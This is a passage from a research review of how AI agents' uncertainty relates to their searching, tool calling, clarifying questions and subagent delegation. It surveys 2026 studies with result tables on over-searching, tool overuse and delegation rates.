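An experimenter can also keep the question the same and make the evidence worse. *DeepStress* (Rousseau, Damnati and Béchet, 2026) replaced the search engine with a program that wrote a document for every query. The program could make the document irrelevant or false, or make it look like a page from an untrustworthy website. Twelve search agents answered 400 questions under each condition, with up to 100 tool calls per question.

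When every document was bad in one of these ways, average resource use rose from 10,900 to 20,500 units, counting tokens plus a fixed amount for each search. The increase varied widely. Resource use rose 3.5-fold for GPT-5-nano at medium effort, while AutoRefine, a small agent that alternates between searching and summarising what it has found, used almost the same amount as before.

Thinking effort again made a large difference to whether models kept searching or gave up. Given irrelevant documents, the GPT models tended to say they didn't have enough information at low effort, and to search until they ran out of tool calls at high effort. With untrustworthy-looking documents, GPT-5-mini at high effort hit the tool-call limit on 62.7% of questions, up from 32.0%. At low effort, it declined to answer 22.5% of them, up from 14.0%.

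These experiments show that missing or bad information can make agents spend more, but not that doubt is the reason. Neither Bai and colleagues nor Smékal measured how sure an agent was of succeeding as it worked. A bare description creates extra work that the agent would have to do even if it were certain of finishing. A false document can raise spending by contradicting information the model already had, or lower it by supplying a confident wrong answer.

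### When researchers measure the doubt itself

The clearest positive result comes from small search agents. Sun, Wu and Mao (2026), in *Search When Needed, Proceed When Reliable*, looked at single decisions about whether to search. At each one they had the model write its next intermediate conclusion several times without the new search results, and measured how improbable the model's own wording was:

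$$U(y \mid c) = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p(x_t \mid c, x_{<t})$$

Here $y$ is the conclusion, $x_1$ to $x_T$ are its tokens, and $c$ is all the preceding text in the model's context. The formula averages how unlikely each token was under the model, so $U$ is low when the model would write nearly the same conclusion every time. Conclusions with a higher $U$ were correct less often, so $U$ is a usable measure of doubt.

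The agents searched more often when $U$ was higher. Sun and colleagues had trained their agent to do this, with rewards computed from the same measure, so training partly explains its behaviour. But an agent trained with an older method also searched often when $U$ was high. It differed from the new agent mainly by searching more when $U$ was low.

After the new training, searches per question fell from 1.51 to 1.19 on questions that take one fact to answer and rose from 2.09 to 2.23 on questions that combine several facts. Accuracy improved on both kinds. An agent that weighs the value of information should search this way. The evidence is still an association, because hard questions could raise both $U$ and the number of searches. The agents were also limited to four searches per question.

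Researchers find larger gaps between doubt and action when they ask agents for their own judgments. In *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway* (Zhang, Wan and colleagues, 2026), agents answered questions with a search tool that the experimenters could break so that it returned irrelevant paragraphs. After each result, the experimenters asked whether it was useful, and what the agent's chance of success was if it answered now and if it continued. They asked in a separate copy of the conversation, so the agent did not see these questions or its replies when it went on with the task.

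The agents correctly judged 97% to 100% of the broken tool's results useless, but most of them kept searching. When their own estimates favoured answering immediately, Llama-3.1-8B answered 32 times out of 595 and Qwen2.5-7B 267 times out of 2,443. Each further useless result made the small models very slightly less likely to answer.

Mistaken estimates explain only part of the searching. Qwen3-8B overestimated how much continuing would help, and Llama-3.1-8B underestimated its chances if it answered at once. But Qwen2.5-7B also mostly kept searching, even though it overestimated its chances of answering correctly at once. The counts above also cover only points where a model's own estimates favoured answering. The original prompt didn't mention that the number of actions was limited, so continuing was more reasonable than it looks. Most of these models are also small by current standards,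 and Claude Sonnet 5, the strongest of them, did base its decision to stop partly on the evidence without being told to. But for most of the agents, the chances they reported poorly predicted whether they would spend more.

Other agents stop too early, while they are still unsure. *Lazy Agents Answer Against Their Own Beliefs* (Sin, Feng and colleagues, 2026) tested vision-language models on puzzles such as finding an object under one of several cups. Before each move, the model had to list the answers that were still possible, and the simulator could calculate the correct list. The models were prompted to answer only once the evidence was conclusive.

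When the evidence was insufficient and their own lists still had several answers, untrained models answered anyway on 3% to 68% of those turns, depending on the model and the puzzle. Training reduced that to between 0.1% and 2.2%. The trained models weren't consistently better at working out which answers remained, but they had learned to act on their lists. Training can therefore create the link between stated doubt and further effort, and an untrained model without that link may still have the information.

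*Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) found the same disconnect in models that were not acting as agents. The models often described their uncertainty accurately but then failed to use it when deciding whether to risk an answer, even when errors carried severe penalties.

Stated confidence may be the wrong thing to measure, though, if something else inside the model guides its decisions. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) tested this in Gemma 3 27B by finding the activation pattern that separated confident from unconfident responses, then adding or subtracting it while the model worked. The model declined to answer 66.5% of questions when its confidence was pushed down as far as possible, and 7.0% when its confidence was pushed up.

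This is causal evidence that the model's internal confidence affects whether it answers, but the model had no option to use more resources. A similar test on an agent would raise and lower the confidence signal during a run and count the searches that follow. Until someone runs that test, the claim that doubt causes agents to use more resources rests on correlations and on manipulations that change several things at once.

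The correlations aren't stable, either. *AlphaDiana* (2026) compared tool use with token entropy, which is high when the model spreads its probability over many possible next tokens. It used the same model and test questions but changed the harness, the software around the model. In one harness, entropy fell as the number of tool calls rose. In another, among runs that ended in a wrong answer, entropy was highest at a moderate number of calls. If the sign of the relationship depends on the harness, a result from one harness may not hold in another.

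Researchers also can't reliably measure a model's doubt by counting phrases such as "wait" or "let me recheck". *The Mirage of Calibrated Confidence* (2026) measured the confidence of two small vision-language models just before and just after such phrases and found no consistent drop.

### Does doubt show where extra effort would help?

Long research tasks suggest why confidence and spending are hard to connect. In *Last Step Matters*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) had five models state their confidence at every step of web searches of up to 80 tool calls. On BrowseComp, a set of questions whose answers are hard to find online, the models announced a change of direction in 86.8% of runs, and 8.5 times per run on average.

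In one of their examples, an agent is looking for a headmaster who taught a Nobel laureate and later became an ambassador. Over four searches, its confidence falls from 70% to 55% and it changes its approach twice. Its confidence then rises to 85% when it opens the right person's page. Productive escalation should look like this, with the agent trying something new after its confidence falls. But this is only one example, and their analysis relates confidence to the final outcome, not to the number of searches that follow. Halfway through a run, stated confidence predicted success barely better than chance.

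A harness could give an agent extra help whenever its uncertainty is high. This works only if the uncertain steps are the ones where help makes a difference. Li, Duan and colleagues (2026) tested this in *From Uncertainty to Action*. They went back to every step except the last in each of 1,864 runs. At each step they tried four kinds of help, such as a prompt to reflect or an action written by a stronger model, and let the agent continue to the end. This produced about 82,000 alternative endings.

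Uncertainty was moderately good at predicting which runs would fail, with an AUROC of up to 0.73, but nearly useless for choosing the step at which to help. In the tests with advice drawn from past failures, the best of 14 uncertainty measures had a median rank correlation of only 0.15 with the actual benefit of helping at each step. Helping at a random step of a run that would have succeeded lowered the average score by up to 0.14 for one model and 0.32 for the other, on a scale from 0 to 1.

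So an agent that used more resources whenever it was unsure would often use them at the wrong moment. A learned rule that combined all 14 measures and left most successful runs alone did better, raising scores by an average of 7.8 points compared with no help. The gain came from training the rule on the measured benefit of intervening, which differs from how unsure the agent is.

### Do agents ask instead?

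An agent that lacks a fact can also ask the user for it, which takes a few tokens and some of the user's time. Agents usually don't do this well unprompted. In Trinh and colleagues' experiment, models that could solve most tasks with full information solved far fewer, in one case almost none, when they had to notice what was missing and ask for it.

*Ambig-SWE* (2025) removed details from the SWE-bench Verified tasks and found that models struggled to tell the incomplete descriptions from the complete ones. When the models interacted with a simulated user, they obtained the missing details and performed up to 74% better than when they worked alone.

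*Accurate but Not Humble* (2026) separates three things an agent should do about a gap or a contradiction: notice it, try to resolve it with tools, and tell the user about any remaining doubt. The agent in its opening example does none of them. An agent like that won't use extra resources, because it never notices that there is anything to resolve.

Telling the harness to ask whenever there is doubt has the opposite problem, because it leads to unnecessary questions. *CONTRA* (2026) compared several methods on coding tasks with a limit of five questions. Methods that left the decision to the model often missed necessary questions. Another method, ClarifyGPT, has the model write several programs and asks about the points where they behave differently. It found more questions to ask, but many were unnecessary. A further filter that kept only the key questions gave the best balance for all four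 agents tested.

A question also helps only if the user can answer it. *Asking What Matters* (2026) trained a model called Clariti to ask questions that matter for the task and that a user can plausibly answer. Clariti matched GPT-5's performance with 3.0 questions per task instead of 5.1. The simulated client in Li and colleagues' SWE-Clar benchmark is easier to work with than most real clients, because it has the complete requirements and a second agent checks its replies for accuracy before they go out.

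The amount a good question saves depends on whether the agent could have found the missing fact by itself. Where it could, Smékal's results suggest that a reply restoring everything the bare user story left out would cut the cost of the run by roughly 23%, which is usually less than the user's time is worth. Asking is much more worthwhile when the fact isn't in the code at all.

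## Do agents call tools because they need them?

Most models often search when they could answer without searching, and skip searches that would have helped. How often an agent calls a tool depends more on its model and prompt than on how likely it is to be wrong.

### Need, utility and affordability

In *To Call or Not to Call*, Wu, Lee and colleagues (2026) separate three questions about a tool call: whether the model would do badly without the tool (*need*), how much the tool improves or worsens the result (*utility*), and whether the improvement is worth the price (*affordability*). To measure need and utility, they ran each model on each task without the tool, with the tool required, and with the choice left to the model.

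Write $s_0$ for the score without the tool and $s_1$ for the score with the tool compulsory, both between 0 and 1. The model needs the tool if $s_0$ is below an acceptable level, and the tool's utility is

$$\Delta = s_1 - s_0$$

A model that would score 0.7 out of 1 without a tool can gain at most 0.3 by calling one, and a model that would already score 1 can't improve but could do worse. Even a model that needs help may not benefit from a tool call, because the tool may be unable to supply what the model lacks.

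If calls used no resources, the best policy would be to call the tool whenever $\Delta$ is above zero. No real agent could match this policy, because it requires knowing the results with and without the call before choosing. Part of its advantage over real agents is luck, since two attempts at the same question can differ by chance and the policy always keeps the better one.

### What models do when they can choose

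In the main test, seven models each wrote one paragraph about each of 500 names from real ChatGPT conversations, such as CDA01, an electrical part. Another model, GPT-4o, split each paragraph into separate claims and checked them on the web. A paragraph's score was the share of its claims that were correct. A paragraph with no claims scored zero, so a model got no credit for admitting that it didn't recognise a name.

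| Model | Score without search | Score with compulsory search | Score with free choice | Best possible score | Searches made | Searches under the best policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.85 | 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.94 | 32% | 39% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.61 | 0.76 | 0.72 | 0.81 | 30% | 61% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 0.70 | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.88 | 56% | 51% |
| Qwen3-30B-IT | 0.68 | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.87 | 95% | 60% |
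| Gemma3-27B | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.85 | 92% | 59% |
| Llama3.2-3B | 0.58 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.83 | 100% | 57% |
| Mistral3.1-24B | 0.70 | 0.83 | 0.70 | 0.88 | 0% | 51% |

The models ranged from searching for none of the names to searching for all of them, but the best policy for each model was to search for between 39% and 61%. So differences in how useful search was to each model explain little of the variation in how often they searched.

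GPT-5.5 made nearly the right number of searches but scored 0.85, the same as it did without search. GPT-OSS-120B searched for only 30% of the names, yet its searches raised its average score by 0.11, or about 0.37 per search. The best policy gains about 0.33 per search, so GPT-OSS-120B chose its searches well but made too few.

Requiring a model to search every time can improve some paragraphs and make others worse. Wu and colleagues sorted GPT-OSS-120B's paragraphs into three bands by score: below 0.1, between 0.1 and 0.9, and above 0.9. Of the 350 paragraphs that fell in the lower two bands without search, compulsory search moved 154 to a higher band. Of the 150 already in the top band, it moved 48 down. Some of those 48 might have dropped in any rewrite, because a paragraph in the top band can only stay there or fall.

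In one of the failures, the name was "Sky Blue". Without search, GPT-OSS-120B described the colour and scored 1. The search results were about Coventry City (an English football club nicknamed the Sky Blues) and a women's team in New Jersey. Given those results, the model wrote about football and scored 0.58.

The figures probably overstate how much GPT-OSS-120B under-uses search. The best policy would search for 61% of the names, or about 305, but only 154 paragraphs moved up a band. The others improved within their band, and some of those gains may be too small to justify a search once the resources it uses are counted.

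Wu and colleagues also asked each model whether it needed help with a question, without mentioning any tool. GPT-OSS-120B mostly searched when it had answered yes. GPT-5.5 sometimes searched after answering no, and Llama3.2-3B searched regardless of its answer. Small changes in the question's wording noticeably changed the answers.

For most of the open models, a small classifier predicted whether a search was needed more accurately than the model itself did. Wu and colleagues trained the classifier on the model's internal state after the model had read the question. When the classifier decided whether to search, GPT-OSS-120B searched for 72% of the names and scored 0.76, the same as when it searched for all of them. Mistral3.1-24B's score rose from 0.70 to 0.79.

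Need was a poor guide to whether a model should call a tool it couldn't use well. On arithmetic word problems with large numbers, Mistral3.1-24B was right 52% of the time without a calculator and 28% of the time when it had to use one. The need classifier made the model use the calculator more often, and the model's score fell from 0.51 to 0.43. Classifiers trained to predict utility directly were less reliable, because they also had to predict the tool's output and how well the model would use it.

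### A signal that models don't act on

*LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (Sun, Liu et al., 2026) tested the same idea on a benchmark called When2Tool. Its 18 sets of tasks cover calculations, factual questions, and step-by-step procedures such as working out what a program will print. Each set has easy, medium and hard versions. An easy factual question might ask for the capital of France, while a hard one asks about something the researchers invented, so no model could have learned the answer.

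In tests, six open models with 1.7 to 70 billion parameters used tools heavily even when they didn't need them. On the 750 easy tasks, Qwen3-1.7B made 864 tool calls and Llama-3.3-70B made 1,482.

Prompts gave poor control over when the models called tools. Telling the models to use tools only if necessary changed almost nothing. Telling them that tools were expensive cut calls by 0.46 per task, but it also lowered accuracy by 6.3 percentage points on easy tasks and 11.1 on hard ones. Asking the models to reason about whether they needed a tool before acting often made things worse. Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy fell from 79.5% to 31.2% because it announced tool calls without producing valid ones.

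Sun and colleagues then ran the tasks without tools to see which ones each model failed. They trained a linear classifier to predict those failures from the model's internal state at the end of the prompt, before the model had written anything. Its AUROC ranged from 0.89 to 0.96 across models.

The harness acted on the prediction by writing the first sentence of the model's reply, which said either that the model could manage without a tool or that it needed one. The model then wrote the rest. On average, this reduced tool calls by 38% and accuracy by 1.7 percentage points. Calls fell by 0.66 per task on easy tasks and by only 0.24 on hard ones, as expected if the classifier detects when a tool is needed.

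The models differed widely around this average. Accuracy fell by about ten points for Llama-3.1-8B and rose by about five for Llama-3.3-70B. The larger Llama model also made nearly the same number of calls at every classifier threshold, so the instruction in the sentence had little effect on how often it called tools. The result is clearer for Qwen3-4B, whose calls fell from 0.94 to 0.58 per task while its accuracy slipped from 89.2% to 88.5%.

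The internal signal was also more useful than the model's stated confidence. Lin and colleagues point out that a rule for calling tools when confidence is low needs a calibrated estimate, which is difficult to get when models use tools. With Qwen3-4B making about 0.76 calls per task, accuracy was 90.4% when the classifier decided whether to call a tool and 87.1% when the decision was based on asking the model if it could do the task without one.

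On harder search questions, part of the saving evidently came from removing many repeated searches that did no good, which didn't require knowing which questions needed a search. On 250 questions from HotpotQA, which require combining two facts, the method cut Qwen3-4B's searches from 802 to 404. Telling the model that tool use was mandatory cut them to 367, with the same accuracy as the ordinary prompt.

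"Already know" is also a strong description of what the classifier found. The classifier was trained on labels the model never sees, which show the tasks the model had failed. The model's internal state may contain features that tend to go with failure, such as long numbers or unfamiliar names, without the model combining them into a judgement about whether it needs a tool. A classifier trained only to separate easy tasks from hard ones did nearly as well at one setting, with 82.2% accuracy compared with 84.8% for a similar number of calls. Relying on difficulty would be a weakness in a monitor meant to tell one attempt from another, but the decision to call a tool does depend mostly on how hard the task is.

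Whatever the signal is, it has little effect on what the model does. Sun and colleagues tried to change that by training Qwen3-4B itself on 6,000 examples of when to answer directly and when to call a tool, but the model then made slightly more calls, 1.00 per task. So a model's poor choice of tool calls doesn't show that it lacks information about its limits, and an agent may call a tool for reasons unrelated to those limits.

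Gong, Han and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Agentic LLMs Decide to Call Tools?*, found a single activation pattern that controls whether Qwen3-8B calls a tool or replies in text. They gave the model pairs of coding requests that differed only in the verb, such as "write" and "discuss", and kept the pairs in which changing the verb changed the model's choice. They then derived the pattern by comparing the model's internal activity on the two versions. Adding the pattern made the model call a tool on every held-out "discuss"-type request, and subtracting it stopped every call on the "write"-type requests.

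The same pattern also controlled tool calls in long customer-service conversations, though less completely. Subtracting it stopped 36.7% of the calls the model would have made, and adding it produced calls on 70.0% of the turns where the model would have replied in text. A random pattern of the same size had almost no effect. Gong and colleagues found similar mechanisms in seven models.

The harness's prompt includes a template for formatting tool calls, which strongly affects whether the model calls a tool by default. With the full prompt and a neutrally worded coding task, the model called a tool with a probability of 0.85. Without the template, it almost never did. Words such as "discuss" lower the probability to 0.004 even when the template is present. An agent can therefore call a tool just because its prompt contains a template and a task, even if it has no doubt about the answer. Gong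 and colleagues didn't measure confidence, so doubt could still influence calls through the same pattern.

### Searching too much and too little

In *SMART*, Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues (2025) counted how often models used tools for questions they could answer without them. On grade-school maths problems, Llama-3.1-8B did this on 66% of all questions and Mistral-7B on 30%. They also gave 50 problems that needed no tools to XAgent, an agent system built on GPT models, and told it to use tools only when necessary. It used its file system 35 times, in some cases just to save results it had no further use for.

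Qian and colleagues suggest that models overuse tools because they are unsure of their own abilities and because looking something up seems easier than reasoning. They didn't test either explanation. Doubt about the answer also wouldn't explain why a model calls a tool to save a file.

They then trained models on worked examples that gave a reason at each step for using a tool or not. Llama-3.1-8B's rate of unnecessary use fell from 66% to 38% on the grade-school problems but barely changed on harder maths problems. In tasks where the tool was asking the user a question, training made some models use it more often. Mistral-Nemo, which had asked too little before training, went from 1.8 calls per task to 3.3 on requests that typically left out two to four details.

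*Search Wisely* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) measured unnecessary and missed searches in two search agents with 7 billion parameters. Search-R1 could have answered from memory at 27.7% of the steps where it searched, and it made mistakes at 34.0% of the steps where it didn't. For R1-Searcher, the figures were 20.2% and 63%.

These rates only roughly measure over-search and under-search. If an agent makes a mistake at a step where it didn't search, the cause may be bad reasoning that no search would have fixed. A search may also have been worth making even if the agent would have guessed correctly without it.

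*Search Wisely* also links poor searching to low confidence, which it measures as the probability of the least likely token in the model's search queries. Answers were generally more accurate when this probability was higher. This doesn't show that low confidence causes extra searches, because the paper compares answers with each other, not searching with stopping.

They used this measure to train a 3-billion-parameter agent, rewarding it only when its answer was correct and it was confident in any searches it made. It over-searched slightly less than an agent trained the ordinary way (19.9% of search steps, compared with 21.1%) and made fewer mistakes at steps without a search (34.7%, compared with 42.0%). Most of the improvement therefore came from reducing under-search. *SAAS* (2026) notes that earlier methods of this kind often lack a single mechanism for deciding both when to start searching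 and when to stop.

Unanswerable questions are a harder test because searching cannot settle them. *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* (Xie, Gopinath and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on 1,188 questions, half of them unanswerable. The unanswerable ones were about future events, rested on false premises ("How many eggs do tigers lay?"), or were ambiguous ("What is the capital of Georgia?").

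Search raised average accuracy on the answerable questions from 55.5% to 68.8%. On the unanswerable ones, it made eight of the nine models less likely to decline or point out the problem. For most, the change was a few points, but Hermes3-3B fell from 60.8% to 27.5%. The models did worst on ambiguous questions, where it is unclear what the user meant. With search, they handled 22.0% of these correctly on average.

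Xie and colleagues suggest that models treat the lack of an answer as a sign that they haven't searched enough. Documents usually record what people know, and few state that a question has no answer. Only 13% to 22% of the documents that the models retrieved for unanswerable questions contained evidence that the question was unanswerable. The models can respond to such evidence. When all the retrieved documents contained it, they correctly declined to answer about 90% of the time or more.

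Worse documents also led to more searching. When Xie and colleagues replaced Wikipedia with a noisy collection of web text, agents used 3.6 times as many resources per correct response. As with Rousseau and colleagues' false documents, the agents may have searched more because they were uncertain or simply because they had not found a usable result.

### How much is doubt and how much is habit?

Zeng, You and colleagues (2026) make the most direct comparison of doubt and tool use in *The Tool-Overuse Illusion*. They had models answer each maths problem in a set 1,024 times without tools, which gives a good estimate of how likely a model is to be right and how much its answers vary. Then they gave the models tools and counted the calls.

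Models didn't consistently make fewer tool calls on problems they were more likely to get right. Qwen3-8B averaged 2.2 calls on problems it solved more than 90% of the time, but often made none on problems it solved less than 20% of the time. Tools helped it most on problems it solved 20% to 40% of the time. Zeng and colleagues conclude that models misjudge what they know, but the same pattern would appear if the models didn't judge what they knew before calling a tool.

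Six stronger models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3, showed a similar pattern on grade-school problems. They averaged 0.53 tool calls on problems they usually solved unaided and 0.58 on those they usually failed. GPT-5.2 made more calls on the problems it usually failed (0.20, up from 0.10), while Claude Haiku 4.5 made fewer (0.33, down from 0.44).

GPT-5.5's behaviour across the tasks in *To Call or Not to Call* also fits poorly with doubt:

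| Task | Tool | Score without tool | Score with compulsory tool | Calls made | Calls under the best policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Describing names | Search | 0.85 | 0.86 | 32% | 39% |
| Short factual questions | Search | 0.65 | 0.57 | 49% | 11% |
| Word problems with large numbers | Calculator | 0.72 | 0.75 | 29% | 4% |
| Multiplying several numbers | Calculator | 0.99 | 1.00 | 66% | 1% |

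GPT-5.5 used the calculator on 66% of the multiplications, although it was right 99% of the time without it. It used the calculator on only 29% of the word problems, where it was wrong far more often. The calculator corrected more answers on the word problems than on the multiplications, even though it can't fix bad reasoning. The model seems to call the calculator when a question looks like a calculation. The calculator was free, so the extra calls wasted little beyond tokens.

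Search did more harm on the short factual questions, where requiring it corrected 11% of GPT-5.5's answers but turned about 19% from right to wrong. When the model could choose whether to search, it did so more than four times as often as the best policy would have, and its score rose only from 0.65 to 0.66.

Doubt does seem to affect which questions some models use tools on. GPT-OSS-120B mostly searched when it had said it needed help, and its searches were worth making. The small search agents that Sun, Wu and Mao studied also searched more when their conclusions were less certain. But a model's overall rate of tool use seems to be mainly a habit that comes from its training and from how the harness presents the tools. No one has yet measured how much each factor contributes.

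Zeng and colleagues showed that training can teach a model to call tools unnecessarily, and can also remove much of that habit. When they rewarded a model only for correct final answers, its tool use rose by as much as 65% during training. When the reward also depended on the number of calls, tool use fell by 66.7% in a model with 7 billion parameters and by 60.7% in one with 32 billion, with no loss of accuracy, so well over half of the calls had been unnecessary, at least on those maths problems.

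## When do agents create more agents?

Starting a subagent is usually just another tool call, and models differ in how readily they do it as much as in how readily they search. Some delegate on almost every task, including tasks that one agent could do efficiently alone. The product's settings and the harness's description of the available subagents also strongly affect how often models delegate. The studies that counted subagents didn't measure how certain the parent agent was, so their results can't show whether uncertainty played a part.

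### What happens when an agent starts another

OpenAI offers developers a multi-agent feature for GPT-6.2 Astra and several of its other models. A parent agent can start a subagent with a task, send it a message, assign it more work, interrupt it, wait for an update, or list all the agents and their status. Each subagent runs its own loop with the same model and tools as its parent and can start subagents of its own.

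The agent with the invoice bug might start a subagent to check whether any change last month affected invoice dates. The subagent searches the code, reads files and writes a short report. The harness adds the report to the parent's history, but not the searches or the files the subagent read.

When a subagent returns only a short report, the parent's history stays short. *The Harness Effect* (Ali, Novik and colleagues, 2026) describes a harness built by their company, Writer, that limits each report to 8 KB, or roughly 2,000 tokens of English. A subagent that works for 20 turns and adds 2,000 tokens on each turn ends with a history of 40,000 tokens, but it processes 420,000 in total because it re-reads its history on every turn. Of the subagent's work, the parent re-reads only the 2,000-token report on its later turns. But the parent can't see what the report left out, and if it opens the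 same files to check, it repeats the subagent's reading.

A subagent can start with an empty history or with a copy of its parent's. If the history is empty, the subagent has only the parent's instruction to work from, so it may have to reread files the parent has already read. A copy gives it more information, but it rereads that copy on every turn.

Copying the parent's history to a subagent usually costs more than starting the subagent without it. If the parent has a history of 80,000 tokens and the subagent takes 20 turns, the subagent processes the copy on every turn, which adds 1.6 million tokens to the 420,000 it would process anyway. At GPT-6 Astra's prices, the subagent's input would cost $2.48 instead of $0.88, even if the cache already holds the parent's history. Rereading three files of 6,000 tokens each would add only 18,000 tokens to the subagent's history, compared with 80,000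 for the copy.

In *Sub Agents are Fully Hydrating Parents Context*, a thread on OpenAI's user forum, a Codex user compared the token use of two overnight jobs on two computers. The job that started 360 subagents from an old, long session used 2.6 times as many tokens as the job that started 352 from a new session. Another user had Codex inspect its own source code and reported that subagents by default inherit the parent's conversation, minus its reasoning and tool-call records. The comparison is an anecdote, and the two jobs may have differed in other ways, but the ratio is about what copying a long history would produce.

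According to Ali and colleagues, Anthropic reports from measurements of its own systems that a single agent uses about four times as many tokens as a chat, and a multi-agent system about 15 times as many. The multi-agent system therefore uses nearly four times as many tokens as the single agent. Splitting the work should by itself reduce token use, so the extra tokens must come from additional work, repeated reading or coordination. Anthropic believes that only valuable tasks that can run in parallel justify using this many tokens.

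On Anthropic's research tests, token use accounted for about 80% of the variation in performance. That is a reason to use more tokens on research, but it doesn't show whether several agents would use them better than one agent that works for longer.

### Who decides to delegate?

Codex has changed its rule for starting subagents at least once in 2026. Subagents became generally available on 16 March, according to the programmer and blogger Simon Willison. In May, Codex started them only when the user explicitly asked (OpenAI's *Subagents* page, as it read then). Users who relied on subagents had to repeat their permission turn after turn, while some companies wanted to switch delegation off completely. In response, a new version in June added three settings: never delegate, delegate only on request, and delegate proactively (Vaughan, 2026, *Codex CLI v0.142 Delegation Modes and Token Budgets*).

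According to OpenAI, by September Codex on a user's own computer started subagents when the user asked or when a project's standing instructions called for them. In ChatGPT Work, the company's product for office tasks, the user had to ask at every setting except Ultra, the one with the most reasoning effort. There, the model could delegate without being asked if parallel work would clearly improve speed or quality.

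By default, Alibaba's coding agent, Qwen Code, lets the model decide whether to delegate to a subagent. According to Qwen, the choice depends on the user's request, the current context, the available tools and each subagent's description. A user who wants more delegation can add a phrase such as "MUST BE USED" to a subagent's description.

Developers who use OpenAI's multi-agent feature can use a sentence in the prompt to set when an agent creates subagents. OpenAI suggests two versions. One forbids subagents unless the user asks for them, and the other includes the instruction "Use subagents when parallel work would materially improve speed or quality." The second doesn't mention cost, so an agent that follows it exactly could create a subagent even if the only benefit is saving the user a few minutes.

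The company's general advice is more cautious. It recommends a single agent when each step depends on the one before, when the task is short, or when several agents would need to change the same thing. OpenAI also advises Codex users to start with tasks that mostly involve reading, because agents that edit code at the same time can interfere with each other. Its earlier *Subagents* page warned that if subagents can start their own subagents, a broad instruction to delegate may lead to repeated delegation.

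A count of subagents therefore says little about a model unless the product let the model choose.

### How often models delegate when they can choose

In *MS-Eval*, Ding, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave eight models that choice on 166 office tasks, such as surveying research papers and preparing a presentation about them. They marked 89 tasks as suitable for subagents because parts of the work could run in parallel or the work involved a lot of exploratory reading. They judged that a single agent could do the other 77 efficiently. All the models used the same harness, with the same descriptions of specialised subagents.

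| Model | Delegated when subagents were suitable | Delegated when one agent was enough |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 92.2% | 93.5% |
| GLM-5.3 | 91.1% | 64.9% |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 84.3% | 59.7% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 83.2% | 57.1% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 73.1% | 50.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 60.7% | 29.8% |
| Kimi-K3 | 49.5% | 16.8% |
| MiniMax-M3 | 20.3% | 9.0% |

GPT-5.6-Sol delegated on nearly every task, whether or not the task was suited to delegation. The other seven models delegated 11 to 33 percentage points more often on suitable tasks. The differences between models were much larger, with delegation rates ranging from 9.0% to 93.5% on tasks that one agent could do efficiently.

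The wording of the harness's menu of subagents also had a large effect on delegation. When Ding and colleagues offered DeepSeek-V4-Flash a general planner, explorer and coder, it delegated on 9.0% of the tasks that didn't call for it. When they kept the planner but replaced the other two with six specialists, including a financial-market analyst and an office-report builder, the rate rose to 57.1%. The model and the tasks were the same, so its uncertainty about how to do them can't have risen much. Perhaps the model delegates a task about share prices simply because the menu lists a financial-market analyst.

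Access to subagents raised the average cost per task for nearly every model. GPT-5.6-Sol's average rose by $4.20, and it solved fewer tasks. Qwen3.8-Max's rose by $1.00, but its success rate rose by 10.2 percentage points, which could easily be worth the extra cost. Kimi-K3's success rate rose by the same amount, while its average cost fell by $0.40. It was the only model to improve on both measures, and it delegated on only about a third of the tasks.

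Not all of these gains came from subagents. Across the eight models, Ding and colleagues compared 1,328 pairs of runs, one with subagents available and one without, and classed the effect as beneficial in 625 pairs and harmful in 703. In 305 of the beneficial pairs, the main agent did the whole task itself even though subagents were available, so the improvement must have come from chance or from the different prompt. If we exclude all such pairs, including the harmful ones, 320 beneficial and 449 harmful pairs remain.

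Even ideal delegation was expensive. When the prompt contained a plan for which subagents to start and when, DeepSeek-V4-Flash followed it closely. On the tasks it delegated, it succeeded about as often as a single agent. The tasks it completed took about 13% fewer critical steps, a measure of how long the work takes when agents run in parallel, but cost 3.2 times as much. So when Ding and colleagues say a task "needs" subagents, they mean that delegation should make it more efficient, though the task may still be solvable without them.

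### The accountants' test

*APEX-Accounting* (Benchek, Bennett and colleagues, 2026) found similar differences in habit on harder work. In its 160 tasks, an agent does bookkeeping for ten fictional companies, such as reconciling two sets of records or working out expenses a company owes but hasn't yet paid. The score is the share of an expert's grading criteria that the answer meets.

Eight models did the tasks in two harnesses. One was a simple loop without subagents. The other, modelled on the internal system of the finance company Ramp, let the agent start subagents that could read files but not change them.

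| Model | Runs with subagents | Subagents per task | Score in simple loop | Score in Ramp's harness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 89% | 4.9 | 56.4% | 55.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 69–89% | 2.3–3.2 | 48.0% | 50.4% |
| GLM-5.2 | 69–89% | 2.3–3.2 | 42.7% | 43.2% |
| Grok 4.5 | 69% | 2.3–3.2 | 40.8% | 48.3% |
| Muse Spark 1.1 | 37–40% | 1.1–1.4 | 52.6% | 49.8% |
| Kimi K2.7 Code | 37–40% | 1.1–1.4 | 37.0% | 37.5% |
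| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 12–13% | 0.2–0.4 | 32.4% | 33.7% |
| Qwen3.5 | 12–13% | 0.2–0.4 | 24.4% | 25.3% |

Heavy delegation wasn't associated with larger gains. Fable 5 started the most subagents and scored slightly lower with them than without them. Grok 4.5's 7.5-point improvement was the only change that remained statistically significant after correcting for multiple comparisons. Benchek and colleagues attribute heavy delegation to the model's preferences rather than to any benefit.

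That seems right, although the test can't isolate the effect of subagents because Ramp's harness also blocks repeated identical tool calls, checks the arguments of each call and limits the tools available to the agent. Any of these could have helped Grok 4.5, or hidden whether delegation helped or hurt another model.

More readers may have made so little difference because most of the failures were errors of reasoning. Benchek and colleagues classified 74 failures by the three best models, including Fable 5, and found that reasoning errors made up between 59% and 79% of each model's failures. In one case, Fable 5 treated a programme director's report as a donor's written permission and released $15,000 that the donor had restricted. Fable 5 already had the document but drew the wrong conclusion from it, so a subagent sent to find more documents wouldn't have helped, though one asked to check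 the conclusion might have.

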